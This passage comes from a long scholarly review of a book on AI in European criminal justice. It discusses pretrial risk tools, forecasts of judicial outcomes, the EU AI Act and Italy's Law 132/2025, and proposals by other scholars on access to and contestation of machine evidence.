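The tools also have the best scientific support for the purpose of pretrial detention that is hardest to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Lawyers widely accept that a court may detain a suspect to prevent him from fleeing or tampering with evidence, because this protects the trial. For Quattrocolo, the main threat to the presumption comes from detention that aims to prevent new crimes. Researchers have studied the factors behind reoffending for a century, but she found no convincing independent research showing that the factors used in the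 American tools predict flight. Greater accuracy would not remove this conflict, since even a correct forecast concerns a crime that the suspect has not committed.

Quattrocolo would rather give judges more facts about the individual. A suspect's family circumstances, for example, might show that she is very unlikely to flee. Digital analysis could supply such facts quickly, which matters in Italy because the judge decides on detention before meeting the suspect. Quattrocolo adds that the information must be reliable and neutral, and the software designed for criminal proceedings. But the "complete profile" she has in mind would intrude deeply into private life, and the software that compiled it might be as hard for the defence to check as a risk score.

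Other scholars put more emphasis on the limits of unaided judges. Barresi, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, argues that judges do not always have the time, means or ability to find the right sanction for each person. Italy's constitution requires punishment to aim at rehabilitation, so this is a serious failing, which a good assessment might reduce. *How much algorithm is too much?* proposes treating Italian detention decisions as a problem of maximising a goal within legal limits such as proportionality and the duty to give reasons. It lists consistency and shorter delays among the benefits, and the erosion of individual rights among the risks. The legal limits would largely determine the decisions such a model produced, and someone would still have to decide how much liberty to trade for how much safety.

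### Forecasting judgments

Quattrocolo's example of forecasting judges' decisions comes from the United States. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model of the US Supreme Court that used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. Its inputs included the legal issue in each case, the court the case came from, and each justice's past voting. The model forecast each case using only information from before the decision. Over nearly two centuries of cases, it correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes.

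The result was less impressive than it sounds, because the court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reverse" will often be right. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model beat the best simple rule of this kind by nearly 5%. It also did not read the parties' arguments, so its forecasts contained no legal reasons. The model is now mainly of historical interest, and its accuracy is little guide to the performance of current systems that can read whole case files.

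Its design would be difficult to copy in much of Europe. The US Supreme Court has nine well-known justices who publish their individual votes, while judges in civil-law countries tend to be anonymous, and in some of these countries they are not supposed to sign their decisions. A French law of 2019 goes further, as Quattrocolo notes in chapter 7, by forbidding anyone to reuse the names of judges and court registrars to predict how they decide. The ban protects judges from pressure, but it also makes it harder to discover when two judges in the same court punish the same offence very differently.

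Quattrocolo is mainly concerned with how forecasts affect legal systems without binding precedent. English judges must follow relevant decisions of higher courts, but judges in most civil-law countries are bound by statute and may depart from earlier rulings. If software shows how courts have usually decided a type of case, the parties and the public may expect the same result. Judges may then feel obliged to give special reasons for deciding otherwise, and some will find it easier to conform. The forecast would gain some of the force of precedent, although no legislator had given it any. Each conforming decision would also add to the data and strengthen the next forecast.

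A program may also ignore the difference between courts. In Italy, a trial court's decision that contradicts the Supreme Court can become final if nobody appeals. Quattrocolo observes that such a decision has no value as a precedent, since a higher court would probably have reversed it. A program that only counts results may give it as much weight as a ruling of the Supreme Court, whose legal task is to keep interpretation of the law uniform. English precedent avoids this confusion because it depends on the hierarchy of courts and the reasons for a decision, neither of which appears in a percentage.

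The pressure to conform would not necessarily breach Article 6. Quattrocolo cites Findlay v. the United Kingdom (1997), in which the Strasbourg court found that a court martial whose members ranked below the officer who had convened it was not independent. A forecast has no such authority over a judge, and the court seems unlikely to find a tribunal dependent merely because software has published a likely outcome. A complaint would be much stronger if a ministry used the forecasts to decide judges' promotions.

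There is a good case for some pressure, because it makes a sentence depend less on which judge the defendant gets. A judge who departs from a long line of similar decisions should be able to explain why, and common-law judges work under much stricter constraints without losing their independence. If Quattrocolo is right that an algorithm can curb arbitrariness without removing discretion, a forecast could alert a judge to an unusual result and leave her free to reach it for good reasons.

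Quattrocolo thinks consistency is not enough, because the community must also accept the judgment. She argues that crime is a social construct, so a verdict is not a technical result that a machine could get right more often. This is a good reason to want a judge who can explain a decision to the people it affects. It is a weaker reason to put acceptance above consistency, because a community may accept harsh treatment of an unpopular group. Unequal sentences can also make people stop accepting judgments.

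### The EU AI Act and Italy's Law 132/2025

Quattrocolo's 2019 article described predictive tools as very rare in European criminal trials. Legislators have since set some limits on them. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and adds that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour, which is close to Quattrocolo's test.

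The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. FAIR-PReSONS material on prisons and probation also cites an exception in the European Commission's guidelines for tools that support human-led risk assessment. A judge who considered a score alongside the evidence for the charge would therefore probably not breach the ban.

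The Act instead classes many such tools as "high-risk". These include systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

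Simple points systems may fall outside the Act, because it does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. These systems can still influence a judge as much as systems that learn from data. Article 6 of the Convention covers both kinds, because it protects the defendant from an unfair procedure whatever technology is used.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders and judgments. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026), courts may use only AI tools that the Ministry of Justice has authorised, and only for organisational or procedural support. In June 2026 the decrees needed to implement the law were still drafts.

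Some Italian courts nevertheless have tools much like those that concern Quattrocolo. The Blavatnik School of Government describes a project that the Sant'Anna university in Pisa began in 2019 with the courts of Genoa and Pisa. Its software finds patterns in past decisions and gives judges a benchmark for checking whether a new decision is consistent with them. Courts in Brescia are working with the local university on software that predicts the outcome of a chosen type of case and cites earlier decisions. Law 132/2025 prevents such software from replacing the judge, but Quattrocolo worries that a judge who still decides may feel pressed to follow the forecast. The Genoa and Pisa tool shows how it reached its result, so a judge can at least see what she is disagreeing with. Reserving the decision to her does not settle how much weight she may give the benchmark.

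## How other legal scholars have used the book

General web searches in English, Italian and Spanish found no review of the book. Three works from the University of Bologna cite it only in passing. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2021), an editorial in the European Journal of Crime, Criminal Law and Criminal Justice, lists it in a footnote "among the most recent studies on the topic". Caianiello's *Using AI Systems in the Promotion of EU Defence Rights* (2025) uses the same words in a footnote, five years after the book was published.

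The third citation is in a chapter by Lasagni and Contissa in *Facilitating Judicial Cooperation in the EU* (Lasagni, Contissa and Caianiello, 2025). They list the book and two articles as examples of work on the risks AI poses to fundamental rights. That is only part of Quattrocolo's position, since she wants a neutral inquiry and hopes AI may help overburdened courts. Caianiello also edited the volume with them, so the three citations come from one group of colleagues and don't indicate much about the book's influence elsewhere.

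The editorial could have made more use of the book. It suggests that AI might provide the certainty and predictability criminal law has long sought by replacing unstable human interpretation with "computational certainty". Quattrocolo devotes chapter 5 to what predictability means in criminal justice. People cannot learn what the law forbids from an accurate forecast of a court's decision alone. On verdicts, the editorial is closer to her view. It warns that algorithms find correlations and that statistics about a group cannot establish what one person did, but it cites Caprioli there rather than her.

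Lasagni and Contissa's *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters* (2020) cites an article Quattrocolo published in *Cassazione penale* in 2019, but not her book, which came out the same year as their paper. They cite the article on equality of arms and on the blurred line between preventing crimes and investigating past ones. They also rely on it for their account of an American ruling on SAVRY, a tool that predicts violence by minors. A court in the District of Columbia excluded the tool's assessment because nobody had shown that its application in that case was scientifically sound.

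Quattrocolo also wrote the preface to *Intelligenza artificiale e processo penale* (Di Paolo and Pressacco, 2022), a University of Trento collection on investigations, evidence and judgment. This suggests that she is respected in the Italian debate, but it doesn't show how much the contributors used her book.

### Was it the first?

Quattrocolo's publisher advertises the book as the "first comprehensive review of European approaches" to AI in criminal proceedings, but at least two European books on AI in court came out earlier, in 2018. Jordi Nieva Fenoll, a professor of procedural law in Barcelona, published *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, which Onfray Vivanco (2019) reviewed in *Recesiones bibliográficas*. In France, Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue published *Justice digitale*.

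Judging by their titles, both books are about justice in general, so they do not disprove a claim limited to criminal proceedings. Mitja Gialuz's 2019 article on risk assessment tools in the United States and Europe is closer in subject but covers only one type of tool. In July 2020, a month before Quattrocolo's book, the European Parliament published a study of AI in law enforcement and its impact on fundamental rights. Quattrocolo wrote in 2019 that a comprehensive discussion of AI and criminal justice in Europe had yet to start. She may well have written the first monograph to cover both evidence and judicial decisions from a European perspective.

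"Review of European approaches" is the weaker part of the claim. There was little to review in 2020. Even a year later, according to *Dangerous Liaisons*, AI had supported a court's decision in only a handful of cases. Quattrocolo mostly tests tools, many of them American, against European rights, and the subtitle's word "framework" describes this better.

### A right to an effective remedy

Other scholars have proposed different answers to the problem of software that the defence cannot check. Lasagni and Contissa start from the right to an effective remedy in Article 13 of the Convention and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The remedy must work in practice, and anyone who is punished must be able to have some authority review both the facts and the law. If a judge gives a man a longer sentence partly because a program rated him "high risk", an appeal court cannot fully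 review the sentence unless it can find out how the program reached that rating.

Unlike equality of arms, this argument works even if the prosecutor understands the program no better than the defence.

Lasagni and Contissa doubt that publishing the source code would be enough. In 2016 the French authority on access to administrative documents supported releasing the code of Admission Post-Bac, the system that handled university enrolment. Experts who examined the code still could not reconstruct how the system reached its results, because these also depended on data from outside databases.

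They are equally sceptical of human review, which EU law requires as a safeguard when an automated decision has adverse legal effects. They compare the judge to a doctor using a diagnostic system that is often more accurate than she is. The doctor can catch obvious errors but otherwise can only decide whether to trust the system. They add that human decisions can be just as opaque, because juries in many countries give no reasons and judges often predict a defendant's behaviour from intuition or experience.

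Their first proposal is to certify systems before courts use them, as the EU does with medical devices. Riskier uses would face stricter checks, and independent auditors could inspect the code without making it public. Certification alone might be enough where the only possible penalty is a fine. In more serious cases, a defendant could demand on appeal that a second certified system, from a different manufacturer, repeat the assessment. The idea of a second system comes from aviation, where engineers use several different systems for the same function so that one can reveal or make up for another's failure.

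How much this would help depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the tool flags 380 people, of whom 140 reoffend. If a second tool is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it flags 170 of the 380 again, and 98 of them (58%) reoffend. Of the 210 it clears, 42 (20%) reoffend, the same rate as in the whole group. A defendant whom the second tool clears would therefore have a good argument on appeal. But if both manufacturers trained their tools on the same police records, the second tool may repeat the first one's mistakes, so its agreement would prove little.

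A second score also comes without reasons, so a judge with two conflicting scores still has to decide which one to trust. Lasagni and Contissa themselves argue that Article 6 requires a court to assess the individual case, while these systems place a person in a group. Adding a second system doesn't solve this problem, because it also places the person in a group.

The proposal may work better for evidence than for forecasts. For the disputed Telegram message, a second forensic tool could read the same copy of the man's phone. If the two reports disagreed about whether he sent "Bring it tomorrow", an expert could check the original record. There is no record to check a forecast against until it is too late to matter.

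In their 2025 chapter, Lasagni and colleagues apply the same approach to EncroChat and Sky ECC. According to them, the Sky ECC investigators used an AI tool to decrypt messages and attribute some of them to particular defendants. The investigators did not disclose their tools because they wanted to use them again. The data fell into three sets: everything seized, the part relevant to criminal investigations, and the part relevant to a particular case. Defendants generally received only the third set, so they could not check what the authorities had left out.

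The chapter mainly proposes a right of structured access to the middle set. Dutch courts already offer a model in Sky ECC cases, where the defence could file a reasoned request for parts of this set and examine them on the same platform as the police, first at the national forensic institute and later also remotely. This is more access than the Strasbourg court guaranteed in Yalçınkaya. It would help a defendant who suspects that an exculpatory message is missing, but not if the message had already been lost from the full set, which the chapter would keep closed for privacy and security reasons.

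Lasagni and colleagues also dispute that a tool must be completely secret to be effective. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, among other methods. Quattrocolo and her co-authors also considered these proofs, but acknowledged in 2020 that proving a system applied the same rules to everyone does not explain why it reached a particular result about a particular person.

The chapter also puts some of the responsibility on defence lawyers. Police forces from several countries worked together on these cases, and it calls expecting a single law firm to match them "guiltily naive". It recommends that Europe's bar associations deal jointly with Europol, which stores the full data. This may be the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because lawyers can start without new legislation. They may have to rely on such efforts for some time, since the chapter finds few rights in the AI Act that individuals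 can enforce.

### Safeguards, access and contestation

Roth's chapter *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, in a 2024 Cambridge volume, draws mainly on American law and does not cite Quattrocolo's book. She argues that much of the checking of machine evidence should happen before the trial. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a program, and its programmer can explain a particular result only in broad terms. But the same program is used in many cases, so independent experts can test it thoroughly in advance.

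An American case shows why a chance to challenge the software may come too late. An expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol device, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect the reading. The court still refused to exclude the reading, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had made it wrong in that case, but it ordered changes to the program for future use.

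Roth would therefore let defendants demand independent testing of the software and studies of its accuracy in conditions like those of their own case. Without such studies, a court should sometimes exclude the result. Companies would not have to publish their code for this, because a trusted body could test it privately, as drug regulators do. But testing has limits for programs that estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, because there is no true value to compare their figures with.

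She also wants tests for bias, but legislators must first decide what they mean by fairness. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend, so a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people in the first group who will not reoffend (27%), and 80 of the 800 in the second (10%).

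This is roughly the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial American risk assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants dangerous much more often than white ones, while the tool's manufacturer replied that people with the same score presented the same risk. Roth notes that no tool can be fair by both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Equality of arms is of little use to a defendant with this complaint, because giving his lawyer full access to the tool would not change how it treats the groups.

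Roth proposes that the defence should be able to run the program with different inputs, get the licence and training needed to use it, and see its training data and its earlier results on the same matter. American defendants have reported that they could not get training on Cellebrite, a program that extracts data from phones. The man in the Telegram case would benefit from the access Roth proposes, since his expert could run the police's tool on test phones with known messages. Roth thinks that experimenting with a program may be as valuable as reading its code, which fits Quattrocolo's doubts about disclosure. But where a proper check requires the code, Roth thinks trade secrecy should not be a reason to withhold it.

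Roth would go further and let defendants use the state's technology even when the prosecution had not used it. A defendant who believes an analyst misread a DNA sample could ask for a software analysis. This right is hard to derive from equality of arms, because a prosecutor who has not used the software has gained no advantage from it in that case. Roth accepts that such access would be expensive and that a judge could refuse requests irrelevant to the defence.

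Under her right of contestation, defence representatives would also help design and test the tools before any particular case begins. At trial, a defendant might be entitled to have a second machine check the first, much as Lasagni and Contissa propose.

Roth also insists that people make the important decisions, so a court could not detain someone solely because of a score. Some methods might be unacceptable however accurate they were. She mentions lie detection, which some consider an affront to human dignity. Giving both sides the same lie detector would create equality of arms but would not answer that objection.

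In Europe, most of these demands would need new legislation or a bold court. Roth can build on American defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them and on existing rules about disclosing the basis of expert evidence. A European defendant can already invoke equality of arms under Article 6, but has no general right to a licence for the police's software or to a second risk score.
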